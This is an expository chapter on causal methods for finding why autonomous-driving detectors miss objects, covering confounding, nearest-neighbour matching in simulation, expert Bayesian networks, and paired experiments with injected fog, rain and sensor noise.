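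If the snow on the cars fell earlier in the same storm, the storm is the confounder, because it produces both the falling snow and the cover on the cars. To measure the effect of the falling snow, an engineer should then compare cars with equal cover.

The difference matters when a clean car pulls out of a garage into a snowstorm. Its lidar image has the clutter from the flakes but not the extra points from snow lying on the car. The detector would probably do worse here, although an engineer who knew only the scores for light and heavy snow would expect it to do especially well. The result also may not hold for pedestrians, because Yang and Bos studied only cars. Nor does it show that detection is better in snow than in clear weather, since every frame in both collections contained some snow.

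Differences between sensors can also make weather seem more harmful than it is. Yang and Bos cite Sun and colleagues, who reported that heavy snow reduced vehicle detection by up to 50%. Sun and colleagues had merged four datasets recorded with different lidars, including the original WADS and CADC. If one lidar supplied most of the heavy snow, its weaknesses would look like effects of the weather. Weather benchmarks are therefore safer to interpret when they compare results from a single sensor and list the properties of the objects beside each score.

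### Matching pedestrians with their nearest neighbours

In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) consider it impossible to separate confounding factors in a small annotated set of real images, so they use CARLA, a driving simulator in which they can set the fog and choose the pedestrians. A simulator also helps researchers who only want accurate records, because it can log the exact distance and visibility of every pedestrian.

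Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, used CARLA in this second way. They generated 7,394 street scenes and trained a segmentation network on them. For each pedestrian, they measured the intersection over union between the pixels the network labelled as pedestrian and the correct ones. CARLA takes its pedestrians from a stock of numbered 3D models, and the network did much worse on some than on others. Models 9 and 23 had the lowest averages, and Gannamaneni and colleagues wanted to know whether the 3D models themselves caused the low scores.

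The raw difference between two models can mislead if one of them mostly appears far away or behind other objects. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore compared pedestrians in similar situations:

1. For all 24,424 pedestrians, they took the distance from the car, the visible share of the body, the number of pixels, the area of the bounding box and the position of its left edge. They rescaled each attribute to run from 0 to 1.
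2. Of the two models under comparison, they started with the one that had fewer pedestrians. For each of these, they searched the other model's pedestrians for the nearest neighbour, the one with the smallest straight-line distance in the five attributes.
3. They discarded pairs that were more than 0.2 apart.
4. They subtracted one overlap from the other within each pair and averaged the results.

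The matched pedestrian is a different pedestrian in a similar situation, although he is called a counterfactual. The average over the pairs estimates a causal effect only if no other difference between the paired scenes affects the outcome.

Before relying on the method, they tested whether the attributes were related to the network's results. When they paired pedestrians at random, the differences in overlap had a standard deviation of about 0.35. Matching pairs on a single attribute reduced this by up to 13%, and each further attribute reduced it by less. The attributes therefore explain some of the variation in overlap, but much of it has other sources.

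The table shows how far the weak models, 9 and 23, fell behind the four best ones.

| Models compared | Raw difference in overlap | Difference after matching |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 9 | 0.163 | 0.009 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.156 | 0.051 |
| 24 and 9 | 0.174 | 0.023 |
| 26 and 9 | 0.183 | −0.027 |
| 4 and 23 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 and 23 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 and 23 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 and 23 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

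Matching removes most of the difference for model 9, and in one case slightly reverses it. Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that the network does badly on this model because its pedestrians appear in difficult situations, so adding more of them to the training data would be an inefficient fix. Matching increases the difference for model 23. They think the network probably has a weakness with this model itself, and that more training data could help, since model 23 had only half as many examples as model 26.

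A comparison with the unmatched pedestrians supports the conclusion about model 9. Model 4 pedestrians that were matched with model 9 pedestrians had an average overlap of 0.41, while unmatched model 4 pedestrians had 0.60. The network therefore also struggles with model 4 in situations typical of model 9.

Model 8 has fewer pedestrians than model 9, so the matching for this pair started from model 8, and the result, 0.051, applies to the situations in which model 8 appears. The other three results for model 9 apply to the situations in which model 9 appears. This may be why a larger difference remains.

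Both conclusions warrant caution because Gannamaneni and colleagues kept only pedestrians with an overlap above zero, which excludes complete misses. Suppose that a network misses half the pedestrians of model A entirely and reaches an overlap of 0.6 on the rest, while it finds every pedestrian of model B with an overlap of 0.5. A's average overlap is 0.1 higher than B's if only the pedestrians it found are counted, but 0.2 lower if misses count as zero. The results therefore measure how well the network outlines pedestrians it has at least partly found, not how often it misses them.

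The study also gives no confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell whether 0.009 and 0.051 really differ. One check gives a rough indication of the uncertainty. Gannamaneni and colleagues paired the pedestrians at random, which should reproduce the raw difference, and the result was within about 0.01 of it. The drop from 0.163 to 0.009 is much larger than that. But one simulated person may appear in many frames, and one pedestrian can be paired with several others, so there may be far fewer independent observations than pairs.

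The most serious problem is the choice of attributes. The number of pixels a pedestrian covers depends partly on the 3D model, because a child covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. If the network does badly on a small 3D model because the pedestrian covers few pixels, the pixel count is a step between the 3D model and the result, and the back-door criterion rules out adjusting for it. An adult who matches a child in pixel count will tend to stand farther away or be more hidden, so the comparison removes part of the disadvantage of being small.

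This objection is especially strong in a simulator. If the program picked the 3D models at random, the street scene could not have determined which model appeared where. Pedestrians of model 9 could then have been in more difficult situations only by chance, for example because a few of them walked far from the car for many frames, or because of the model itself, through its height or build. Matching removes differences from both sources without distinguishing between them.

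A developer deciding which training images to generate may still want this comparison, because more images of a small model will not give it more pixels. Someone who has to show that a car detects children as reliably as adults needs to include the effect of size, and so should match on distance and the objects in the way, but not on pixels. This objection applies less to the finding about model 23, because that difference grew after matching. The finding could still be wrong if the models differed in some unrecorded factor. For example, if model 23 walked mostly in the shade, matching on these five attributes would not remove that difference.

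### Networks drawn by experts

Matching treats all recorded attributes alike, but to use a causal graph, the analyst has to state which attributes are causes and which are effects. Adee and colleagues relied on their two lidar experts to decide this instead of searching the data for a graph, partly because the number of possible graphs grows exponentially with the number of factors. Search algorithms can also miss effects that engineers already know about.

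The experts' graph has seven nodes, including weather, occlusion, reflection and missed objects. Adee and colleagues turned it into a Bayesian network by adding a table of probabilities for every node. They filled the tables by counting objects in lidar recordings, mostly from motorways near Stuttgart. For example, if the recordings contained 200 objects with a certain combination of occlusion, reflection and truncation (where part of the object lies outside the sensor's view), and the detector missed 30 of them, the table would give a miss probability of 0.15 for that combination.

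After completing the tables, Adee and colleagues looked for the causes of misses by calculating the probability of a condition given a miss, such as P(largely occluded | miss), which they call causal inference. They compared this with P(daylight | miss) and concluded that heavy occlusion had the greater impact. But these probabilities also depend on how common each condition is. In the luminance example, 41% of missed objects are in sunshine and 19% in snow, although the miss rate in snow is nearly three times the rate in sunshine. To find a causal effect, they would have had to set occlusion in the network and calculate how the miss rate changes.

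The network could support that calculation if the experts drew its arrows correctly. Adee and colleagues used the network to predict misses in held-back data, with an accuracy of 72% to 76% depending on which factor it used. This does not confirm the arrows, since a network with some of them reversed can predict equally well. Adee and colleagues also warn that the graph may omit factors, that rare conditions such as tunnel lighting provide few cases to count, and that the test data came from the same places as the training data.

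An omitted factor would distort the result, and the tables would not show it. This network, for instance, has no node for traffic density, which confounded the effect of occlusion in the two-sensor example. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to search for such omissions.

They began with the experts' network and filled its tables from 80% of the data. For each object in the remaining 20%, they looked up the probability that the network gave to what had happened. A miss of a fully visible object, for example, would get a low probability. They flagged a scene for the experts if more than 5% of its objects had probabilities as low as the lowest 5% in the training data. On average, they flagged 3.68% of the test scenes.

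The experts examined 62 scenes with surprising results for missed objects. They found no new condition in 29 of these scenes. In the other 33 they named several, most often traffic density and vehicle dimensions, each 20 times. They noted label errors in eight cases, so some of the apparent misses may not have been detector errors.

To test a suggested cause, Adee and colleagues added it to the network with an arrow to missed objects, filled the tables again and counted the flagged scenes. Adding traffic density reduced the flagged scenes by about 25%, and drawing an arrow from it to occlusion reduced the scenes with surprising occlusion by about 50%. They therefore accepted traffic density as a common cause of occlusion and misses. They rejected vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) because it increased the flagged scenes by 29%. Road type reduced them by 4%, which the experts found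 inconclusive because 199,645 data points came from motorways and only 863 from urban roads.

The procedure is a practical way to find possible causes, because the experts can name conditions that nobody has labelled yet. It is weaker as a test of whether those conditions cause misses. A fall in the number of flagged scenes means that traffic density helps predict misses once occlusion, truncation and reflection are known, but a factor that merely accompanies the cause can do the same.

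Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a missing third variable could explain the result for traffic density. Vehicle dimensions are one candidate. The experts named them as often as traffic density, but Adee and colleagues did not test them. If dense traffic on motorways includes more lorries, and the detector misses lorries more often than other vehicles, traffic density would pass the test even if it had no effect on misses.

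The test could also reject a real cause. Vehicle activity has four states, so adding it splits the objects behind each entry in the miss table among up to four new entries. Some of the new entries may then be based on only a few objects, so ordinary results can look surprising by chance.

### Choosing what to record

Once a graph includes the suspected common causes, the analyst can use it to decide what to adjust for. An abstract graph in the slides by Neurohr, of the German Aerospace Center, shows why adjusting for every factor that affects both the condition and the misses may not be enough.

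The same arrows can describe a street scene in which an engineer wants to know how much occlusion raises the miss rate. Dense traffic hides pedestrians and also makes them harder to detect, so she has to adjust for it. Traffic is heavier on delivery days and in shopping streets. Delivery days also bring parked vans, which hide more pedestrians, and shopping streets have cluttered windows, which cause more misses.

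If she compares only scenes with equally dense traffic, she creates a new association between delivery days and street type. Dense traffic on an ordinary day suggests a shopping street, but on a delivery day the deliveries may explain it. Among scenes with dense traffic, those recorded on delivery days are therefore less often from shopping streets. They have more parked vans but fewer cluttered backgrounds, which makes occlusion look less harmful than it is.

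Traffic density is a confounder in this graph, but it is also a collider, a common effect of the day and the type of street, so adjusting for it alone is not enough. The engineer can solve this by also adjusting for either the day or the type of street. Neurohr lists the corresponding sets of factors for the abstract graph. She can therefore use the graph to decide what to record before she collects any data. If she records neither the day nor the type of street, this method will not give her the right answer, however much driving data she collects.

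Neurohr applies this reasoning to potential triggering conditions in the CARLA simulator, deriving data requirements from the causal theory, generating the data in simulation, and evaluating the causal effects with pyAgrum, a library for probabilistic graphs. Neurohr also introduces criticality metrics, which score aspects of the danger in a traffic scene and can serve as the outcome instead of a missed detection.

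Such an analysis needs a causal graph even in a simulator. The engineer can randomize the weather, which prevents confounding of its effect, but occlusion depends on how the simulated traffic moves and still shares causes with other conditions. Omitting a common cause from the graph would bias the estimate, as it would with data from real roads.

The omission is easier to discover in a simulator, though, because the program computes every property of the scene, so the engineer can log a forgotten variable and repeat the drives. She can also set the condition directly, rerun the same scenes and compare the change in misses with her estimate. Agreement would support her graph for the simulated streets, but real streets may contain causes that nobody has programmed.

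## Experiments that add weather, noise or new surroundings

Engineers can also add a suspected cause, called an injected condition, to recordings of real streets. For example, they take an image from a clear day, compute a second version with fog, and run the detector on both. The pedestrian, her coat, the parked van and the time of day are the same in both, so none of them can explain a difference in the detector's results.

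Time of day no longer confounds the effect of fog, because the engineer adds fog to every test image, whatever the light. The same is true of other confounders, including those nobody has thought of, so she doesn't need to list them. She can also run the detector on each scene with and without fog, which lets her observe both potential outcomes for every pedestrian.

Adding fog to an image leaves out some of fog's effects on a real road. Drivers switch on their headlamps and slow down, some pedestrians stay at home, and moisture darkens the tarmac. The full effect of do(fog) includes these changes, but the experiment measures only the effect of the fog between the camera and the scene. Separately, it matters how closely the added fog resembles real fog.

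### Adding fog, rain and sensor noise

Fog droplets scatter away some of the light that travels from an object to the camera. They also scatter daylight from other directions into the camera, and this extra light, called airlight, gives fog its pale colour. For each pixel,

image = scene × t + airlight × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here "scene" is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, d is the distance to the object in metres, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The extinction coefficient β describes how quickly the fog weakens light.

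Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, use a β of 0.008 per metre for moderate fog and 0.08 for dense fog. They assume that people can make out an object until its contrast drops to 5%, so visibility is −ln(0.05)/β, which is 375 m in the moderate fog and 37.5 m in the dense fog. For a pedestrian 30 m away, t is exp(−0.24) ≈ 0.79 in the moderate fog and exp(−2.4) ≈ 0.09 in the dense fog.

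Suppose that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, her coat is 40, the road at her feet is 90, and the airlight is 200.

| | Clear air | β = 0.008 | β = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of light from 30 m that arrives | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Brightness of the coat | 40 | 74 | 185 |
| Brightness of the road | 90 | 113 | 190 |
| Difference | 50 | 39 | 5 |

The difference between coat and road shrinks in proportion to t, and in dense fog little of it is left for the detector to use. At 10 m in the same fog, t would be 0.45 and the difference about 22. Because t depends on distance, an engineer needs a distance for every pixel. Halder and colleagues estimated these distances for two well-known collections of street images, using camera and lidar data for KITTI but only the camera image for Cityscapes. If the software places the pedestrian at 20 m instead of 30 m, t in dense fog is 0.20 instead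 of 0.09, and the contrast between her coat and the road is more than twice what it should be.

Rain is harder to render because some drops are visible individually. Halder and colleagues calculated that at 50 mm of rain per hour, only 1.24% of the drops cover a pixel or more. The rest blur together, so the researchers render them with a formula like the one for fog. If that formula measures distance in kilometres, which gives sensible values, this rain has an extinction coefficient of about 0.0043 per metre, roughly half that of moderate fog.

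The software renders nearby raindrops one by one. A physical simulator uses the car's speed to calculate how far each drop travels across the image during the exposure. The software then picks a matching streak from a library and stretches it along this path. Each drop acts as a lens with a 165-degree field of view, so its brightness depends on a large part of the surroundings, which the software has to estimate from the image. It then blurs streaks that are out of focus, blends the streaks into the image, and restores the original average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

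Sensor noise is the easiest condition to inject. The engineer adds a random number to every pixel value, usually from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The difference of 50 between the pixel values of the coat and the road is clear from single pixels when σ = 10, but not when σ = 70. However, a network that averages over 25 neighbouring pixels would reduce the noise's standard deviation from 70 to 14.

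### Pixels, laser points and object lists

Engineers can inject a condition into camera pixels, lidar points, or the list of objects that the detector passes to the driving software. Changing the pixels or lidar points tests the detector, while changing the object list bypasses the detector and tests how the vehicle reacts to errors.

In *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving*, Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026) changed the object list instead of rendering camera images, which takes too much computing power for huge numbers of simulated drives. Their simulator supplies the true positions of the objects, and a causal Bayesian network decides when to delete an object, change its size or merge two objects into one. In this network, darkness, fog and rain reduce contrast and sharpness, which makes errors more likely. The network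 treats a contrast-to-noise ratio below 3 as too low for detection and a ratio above 6 as normally sufficient.

A driver assistance function was tested in three scenarios. In darkness, a stationary car ahead repeatedly vanished from the list of detected objects, but the test vehicle braked almost exactly as it did with perfect sensing. In fog and rain, the vehicle kept nearly the same speed behind a moving car, but its acceleration became jerky. In the third scenario, a car pulled out of the lane, revealing another car ahead. The network merged the two into one wide object that seemed closer than it was, and the vehicle braked unnecessarily.

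The darkness scenario supports Czarnecki and Kuwajima's point that a vehicle can make up for momentary misses. It is not evidence that darkness causes misses, because Fei and colleagues built that into the network. They based the failure probabilities on physical relationships and engineering assumptions, and have not yet calibrated them against real sensors. An engineer who wants to know why a detector misses objects has to change the data that the detector receives.

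### A paired test with 1,000 pedestrians

In a hypothetical example, the engineer takes 1,000 pedestrians from clear recordings, adds fog to each image and runs the detector on both versions.

| | Found in fog | Missed in fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in clear air | 850 | 90 | 940 |
| Missed in clear air | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The miss rate rises from 6% to 13%, so the average causal effect of the injected fog is 7 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain this, she can ignore the 890 pedestrians with the same result in both versions. If the fog made no difference on average, the other 110 should split about evenly between losses and gains, like tosses of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from this:

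(90 − 20)² / (90 + 20) ≈ 44.5

Values above 3.84 occur by chance in about 5% of cases, and a value of 44.5 almost never does. The standard error of the difference is √(110 − 70²/1,000) / 1,000, about 1.03 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 9 points. With two separate groups of 1,000 pedestrians each, the same miss rates would give a wider interval, from 4.4 to 9.6 points.

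Of the 130 pedestrians the detector missed in fog, it found 90 in the clear version, so the probability of necessity is 90/130, or 69%, with an interval from about 61% to 77%. From the two miss rates alone, Tian and Pearl's bounds would place it anywhere between 54% and 100%. The probability of sufficiency is 90/940, or just under 10%.

The detector found the 20 pedestrians only in fog, perhaps because fog hid some clutter behind them or because their scores were close to the threshold. The engineer can find out by making a third version with an irrelevant change, such as slightly different image compression. If this version also loses 20 pedestrians and gains 20 others, about 20 of the 90 losses in fog would probably have happened with any small change. The remaining 70 are 54% of the misses in fog, which is also Tian and Pearl's lower bound.

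The 69% figure applies to the woman on the November road only if she resembles the 130 pedestrians missed in fog. Most of them may have been in full view in daylight. The engineer could repeat the calculation for people in dark coats, half hidden at dusk, and might find that the detector misses most of them in clear air too. This would improve the estimate, but it would still describe a group rather than this particular woman.

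### How effects grow with severity

If fog causes misses, denser fog should usually cause more of them. Researchers therefore often inject a condition at several strengths and plot the error rate against the strength, which medical researchers call a dose-response curve. A steady rise makes it less likely that a quirk of one setting produced the effect, and the curve shows roughly where performance becomes unacceptable. The rise could still come from a rendering flaw that grows with the strength of the condition.

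In an early study from 2019, Halder and colleagues added rain to each image at seven rates, from 1 to 200 mm per hour, and fog at seven densities, with visibility from 750 m down to 30 m. They tested six detectors on 7,480 KITTI images and six segmentation networks on 2,995 Cityscapes images. In the heaviest rain, every detector's average precision fell at least 12% from its clear-weather score, and three fell 25% to 30%. The segmentation networks' performance dropped more, by at least 30% in heavy fog and almost 60% in heavy rain. One of them, ESPNet, ranked among the best three in clear weather but last in the heaviest rain, where its performance dropped 85%.

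All of these networks are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current ones perform, but the shapes of the curves are still useful. Detection scores fell steadily as the fog thickened, but erratically as the rain got heavier. The positions of the drops may be one reason, since a streak across a pedestrian's head probably interferes with detection more than one beside her. An engineer can check this by rendering the same rainfall rate several times with the drops in different positions. If the results vary as much between repetitions as between rainfall rates, a bump in the curve is meaningless.

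In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) applied the method to Alpamayo R1, a newer kind of system that plans a path directly from camera images and writes a short explanation of its plan. They ran the system on 1,996 recorded driving clips, once with the original images and once under each of eight conditions. They measured error as the average distance between the planned path and the path the car actually drove over the next 6.4 seconds. With the original images, the error was 2.00 m.

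| Injected condition | Increase in average error (m) | Clips with a large change of path | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 10 | 0.01 | 18.8% | 0.637 |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 0.07 | 48.5% | 0.020 |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 0.15 | 61.0% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 0.30 | 70.6% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 0.05 | 51.7% | 0.058 |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 0.06 | 34.7% | 0.025 |
| Light fog (visibility about 500 m) | 0.06 | 18.1% | 0.006 |
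| Heavy fog (visibility about 100 m) | 0.09 | 47.3% | 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the condition had no effect. Pairing made these small differences detectable because the error varies so much from clip to clip. With two separate groups of 1,996 clips, the p-value for the increase at σ = 30 would have been about 0.2 instead of 0.020.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj fitted a straight line to the errors at the four noise levels and suggest as a rule of thumb that every 10 units of σ add about 0.05 m to the error. They admit that four points are few for fitting a line. The error also rises faster as noise increases. Each 10 units of σ add about 0.03 m between σ = 10 and 30, but 0.07 m between σ = 50 and 70. The line would therefore probably underestimate the error at σ = 90.

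The column for large changes of path also needs care. It counts clips in which the new path deviated from the original by more than 5 m, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj consider enough to carry a car across several lanes at motorway speed. But their formula combines the deviations at all 64 points of the path into one length. If the path shifts equally at every point, a total of 5 m means a shift of only about 0.6 m. The average deviation over all conditions, about 10 m, is also too large to be a distance on the road, because both paths are on average about 2 m from the true one and so can't be much more than 4 m apart.

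The weakest noise, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj regard as typical of a camera chip, hardly changed the average error but still caused a large change of path in 18.8% of the clips. Light fog did so in 18.1%, so by this measure it disturbed the system no more than the weakest noise did.

Even in such an experiment, only comparisons between injected conditions are protected from confounding. When the system's written explanation changed along with the condition, the path deviated by 21.8 m on average, compared with 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same. But the experimenters did not control the explanation. Strong noise may disturb both the path and the explanation, and some clips may be prone to changes in both. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore describe this link as a correlation.

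### Repeated scenes and many conditions

Both the McNemar statistic and the confidence interval assume that the pedestrians are independent. In a video, the same person appears in many consecutive frames, often with the same result in each. If the 1,000 pedestrians in the invented test were 100 people in ten nearly identical frames each, the statistic would drop from 44.5 to about 4.5, and the interval would run from less than 1 point to more than 13.

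The usual remedy is to resample whole sequences. If the images come from 50 drives, the engineer draws 50 of those drives at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference in miss rates from all the pedestrians in them. She repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If a handful of drives produced most of the losses, this range will be wide. The method is unreliable with very few drives, because resampling cannot add information about streets that nobody filmed.

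Testing many conditions also produces false positives. At the usual 5% significance level, about one in twenty conditions with no effect will seem harmful or helpful by chance. The 2019 study tested 14 conditions on 12 networks, six of them detectors. If someone had tested all 84 detector results for significance, about four would have appeared significant even if rain and fog had no effect.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With the eight conditions in *Lost in Fog*, a p-value would have to be below 0.05/8, or 0.00625. Six of the eight conditions are significant without the correction, but the stronger brightness and the noise at σ = 30 fail the corrected threshold, and light fog only just passes. Priyadershi and Frtunikj themselves applied the correction in another part of the study, where they tested six standard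 filters for cleaning up the images and found that none helped significantly.

Repeating an experiment gives better evidence than correcting a p-value. Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeated the conditions when they tested whether writing an explanation improves the system's planning. With explanations switched on, the error was 2.01 m for the original images, 1.97 m with noise at σ = 30 and 2.02 m in light fog, so the increases of 0.07 m and 0.06 m from the main experiment did not recur. Heavy fog again added about 0.08 m, and noise at σ = 70 about 0.22 m. An engineer can rely on the effects of heavy fog and strong noise on this system, but not on those of light fog and weaker noise.

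### Weather that changes the light as well

Researchers can render the whole scene again with different weather instead of editing recorded images. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, did this for cameras that watch for drones over cities. They took 15 sequences from an existing synthetic dataset and rendered them in a game engine with rain, fog, snow or falling leaves, mostly at two strengths. The buildings, the camera and the drone's flight path stayed the same.

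They then tested several versions of the YOLO detector trained on images without such weather. Compared with the same scenes in clear weather, the miss rate rose by 15.8 percentage points in snow and 12.7 points in fog. The proportion of false alarms among the reported drones hardly changed in either. Snow and fog therefore seem to hide drones rather than create shapes that look like them. By contrast, falling leaves caused more false alarms but changed overall accuracy little.

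The cause of the extra misses is less clear, because when Lenhard and colleagues added the weather, they also dimmed the sunlight, made the colours cooler and paler, and thickened the clouds. These changes make a snowy day more convincing, and a test of whether the detector works in bad weather should include them. But if the dim light caused most of the extra misses, the detector would do almost as badly on a dull day without snow, and training it on images of snowflakes would be the wrong remedy.

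The season may also have an effect. Snow appears only in winter scenes, where the trees are bare, while the clear scenes from the original dataset show trees in full leaf. A drone may be easier or harder to see against bare branches than against leaves. The new dataset includes sunny winter scenes, so researchers could compare snowy and sunny winter days. To isolate the effect of the snowflakes, they would also have to render snow with the sunlight and colours of the clear version.

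The published ranges show only how much the results differ between detectors. The results could also change considerably with other streets, because the tests used 15 sequences from three city models.

Testing factors separately and together shows whether they reinforce each other. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) added fog to Lost and Found, a collection of images of unexpected obstacles on the road. Researchers can use the resulting images to test a network on an unfamiliar object, unfamiliar weather, and both at once.

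### Replacing the background

A detector may rely on an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. Cars in recordings are nearly always on roads, so one can't tell how much the road helps the detector. In *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025) separated objects from their usual surroundings by cutting the labelled objects out of street scenes and pasting them onto unrelated backgrounds, using a different background for each image.

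The table gives the average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, of a detector built on the widely used ResNet-50 network and trained on ordinary Cityscapes images.

| | Original background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 65.4 | 43.1 |
| Images with synthetic fog | 53.8 | 26.3 |

In clear images, the new backgrounds lowered the detector's score by 22 points, about twice as much as the fog did. Together they lowered it by 39 points, more than the sum of the two separate losses. Fog thus appears to do more harm when the surroundings are uninformative, which would make sense if the detector relies on the road when the car is indistinct. But in the combined images, the fog is on the pasted objects and not on the new background, so a pale car may appear in a sharp, colourful landscape. This mismatch could also explain the extra loss.

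Pasting an object onto a new background also causes problems in clear images. It leaves visible edges, and the light on the object no longer matches the light around it. The new background may also contain shapes that interfere with detection. The 22-point drop in precision combines these effects with the loss of the road. As a control, the researchers could have pasted each car onto a different street, or cut it out and pasted it back into its original image. Any drop in precision after pasting a car back into its original image would come from the pasting itself.

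Son and colleagues also proposed a remedy called mask pooling, which averages an object's pixels separately from the background at one step inside the network. With it, the same type of network scored 73.6 on the original images and 59.8 on the random backgrounds. But the method requires the outlines of objects, and they took the correct outlines from the labels even during the test. When they enlarged the outlines by about 10%, the score on the original images dropped to 65.6, practically the same as without the remedy. A car on the road has no such labels, so the scores with correct outlines mainly show how much a detector could gain if it could separate objects from their background.

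### Removing laser points around a car

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather*, asked a similar question about lidar and added the kind of control the pasting experiment lacked. They studied roadside sensors that share data so that one can help another detect cars it would miss alone. Bad weather removes laser points from both the cars and their surroundings. Ma and colleagues wanted to know whether losing the surrounding points is harmful by itself.

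The researchers used recordings made in freezing rain to identify the directions in which laser points persistently go missing. They then deleted the points in these directions from 320 other recorded views, except inside the labelled boxes around objects, so every car kept all of its own points. As a control, they deleted the same number of points at random from outside the boxes, and repeated this three times.

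Before the deletion, the detector correctly found 326 of the 926 labelled cars. With the weather pattern, it lost 72 of these and gained 18 others. With random deletion, it lost between 10 and 18 and gained between 10 and 19. Random deletion produced about as many gains as losses, as expected for scores close to the threshold. The greater harm from the weather pattern must come from where the points were missing, since both deletions removed the same number. The 72 losses are not independent, because the same car can appear at several times and in several views, but random deletion was tested on the same cars.

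Ma and colleagues then traced how the deletion affected the detector. The network represents each patch of ground by a set of numbers, called features, that summarise the laser points in and around it. The researchers ran the detector on the reduced data but replaced the features around the cars with those from the original data. This restored 71 of the 72 lost detections. Replacing the features in areas of equal size elsewhere restored none. Deleting the surroundings therefore harmed detection by changing the features around the cars. The other areas contained fewer laser points and their features had changed less, but these differences are unlikely to explain a result of 71 to 0.

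The method also reveals changes that cancel out in the totals. Ma and colleagues repeated the deletion on a smaller set of views with a detector they had trained to cope with sparse data. The detector found 141 cars before the deletion and 142 afterwards, but it no longer detected 19 of the original cars and detected 20 others.

The number of deleted points also mattered. In simulated scenes, the researchers deleted a growing share of the points in the weather pattern. The detector lost at most one of 216 cars when they deleted up to 75% of those points, but it lost eight when they deleted all of them, so a test that stopped at 75% would have missed the effect.

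### From one experiment to another

Ma and colleagues also tried the deletion on three public recordings, using a different detector. The table shows how many correctly detected vehicles this detector lost.

| Recording | Found before deletion | Lost with the weather pattern | Lost with random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 746 | 23 | 36 |
| 2 | 1,067 | 252 | 40 |
| 3 | 180 | 12 | 7 |

In the second recording, the weather pattern was about six times as harmful as random deletion. In the first, it was less harmful, and the detector gained slightly more vehicles than it lost. The deletion patterns and the detector were the same in all three recordings, so the difference must come from the scenes or the sensors' view of them. An average over the three recordings would depend mainly on how many vehicles came from the second.

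The engineer with the 1,000 pedestrians is in the same position. If she has resampled by drive and the effect remains, she can state in her safety case that fog computed with β = 0.08 raised the miss rate of this version of the network from 6% to 13% on these recordings. The causal claim is sound because nothing else differed between the paired images. It covers only that fog, network and set of streets, so she has to run the test again when her company retrains the network.

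## How far injected weather stands in for real weather

The engineer has measured how computed fog affects her detector. She can apply the result to the November road only if the detector responds to computed fog as it does to real fog. Her paired test cannot show this, because both images in each pair come from the same clear recording.

### What injections leave out

Computed fog leaves the road dry and the lens clean. In real bad weather, the road reflects headlamps and sky, drops gather on the lens, and people put up hoods and umbrellas. The light is also dimmer, so the camera exposes for longer or amplifies the signal, which adds blur or grain. Mohamed and Huang (2026) note in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* that recordings made in dense fog tend to have fewer vehicles and pedestrians per image.

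Adding only falling rain to a recording of a dry motorway leaves out the spray from other vehicles. For *Data Augmentation of Automotive LIDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Situations*, researchers drove on a wet motorway at about 89 km/h and collected 13,162 lidar frames of the spray from a car in the next lane. They then simulated the spray with particles that each represent a lidar detection rather than a drop of water.

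These omissions can make a test too easy or too hard. For example, a pale coat may stand out more against wet tarmac, and a dark coat less.

### Flawed fog and mild fog

A detector may also fail because of flaws in the rendering. Lenhard and colleagues point out that rain overlaid on an image without accounting for the scene's geometry and lighting often produces conspicuous streaks and shifts the colours. Mohamed and Huang found blue or green tints in existing synthetic fog, as well as distant areas that stayed clear. One method of filling gaps in lidar distances placed the sky only 40 to 50 m away. In fog with a visibility of 100 m, about a quarter of the light from 45 m gets through, but only 5% of the light from a building 100 m away. The sky would therefore look clearer than the building in front of it, which doesn't happen in real fog. If this makes the detector fail, the engineer will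 wrongly attribute the failure to fog.

A test can also make the opposite error and pass a detector because the injected fog was too thin. Labels such as "light" and "heavy" do not prevent this, because papers use them for different densities. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) uses "light fog" for an extinction coefficient of 0.03. If that is per metre, as is usual, visibility is about 100 m, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj call heavy fog.

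### Why a realistic look is not enough

Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people 20 pairs of foggy images, one from their own software and one from an older dataset with the same visibility. People found the new fog more realistic in 93% of the comparisons. But when the researchers trained detectors on each kind of fog and then on real foggy images, average precision was 0.272 with the new fog and 0.279 with the old, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Both kinds of fog used the same distance estimates in this test, so the result mainly shows that the tint people disliked made little difference to training.

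In another test, they trained one detector on clear images and two on the same images with computed fog. The fog-trained detectors did better in computed fog but not in real fog. On 1,140 real foggy images, they scored 0.063 and 0.059, compared with 0.065 for the detector trained on clear images. However, all three scores are so low that the change of country and camera probably mattered more than the fog.

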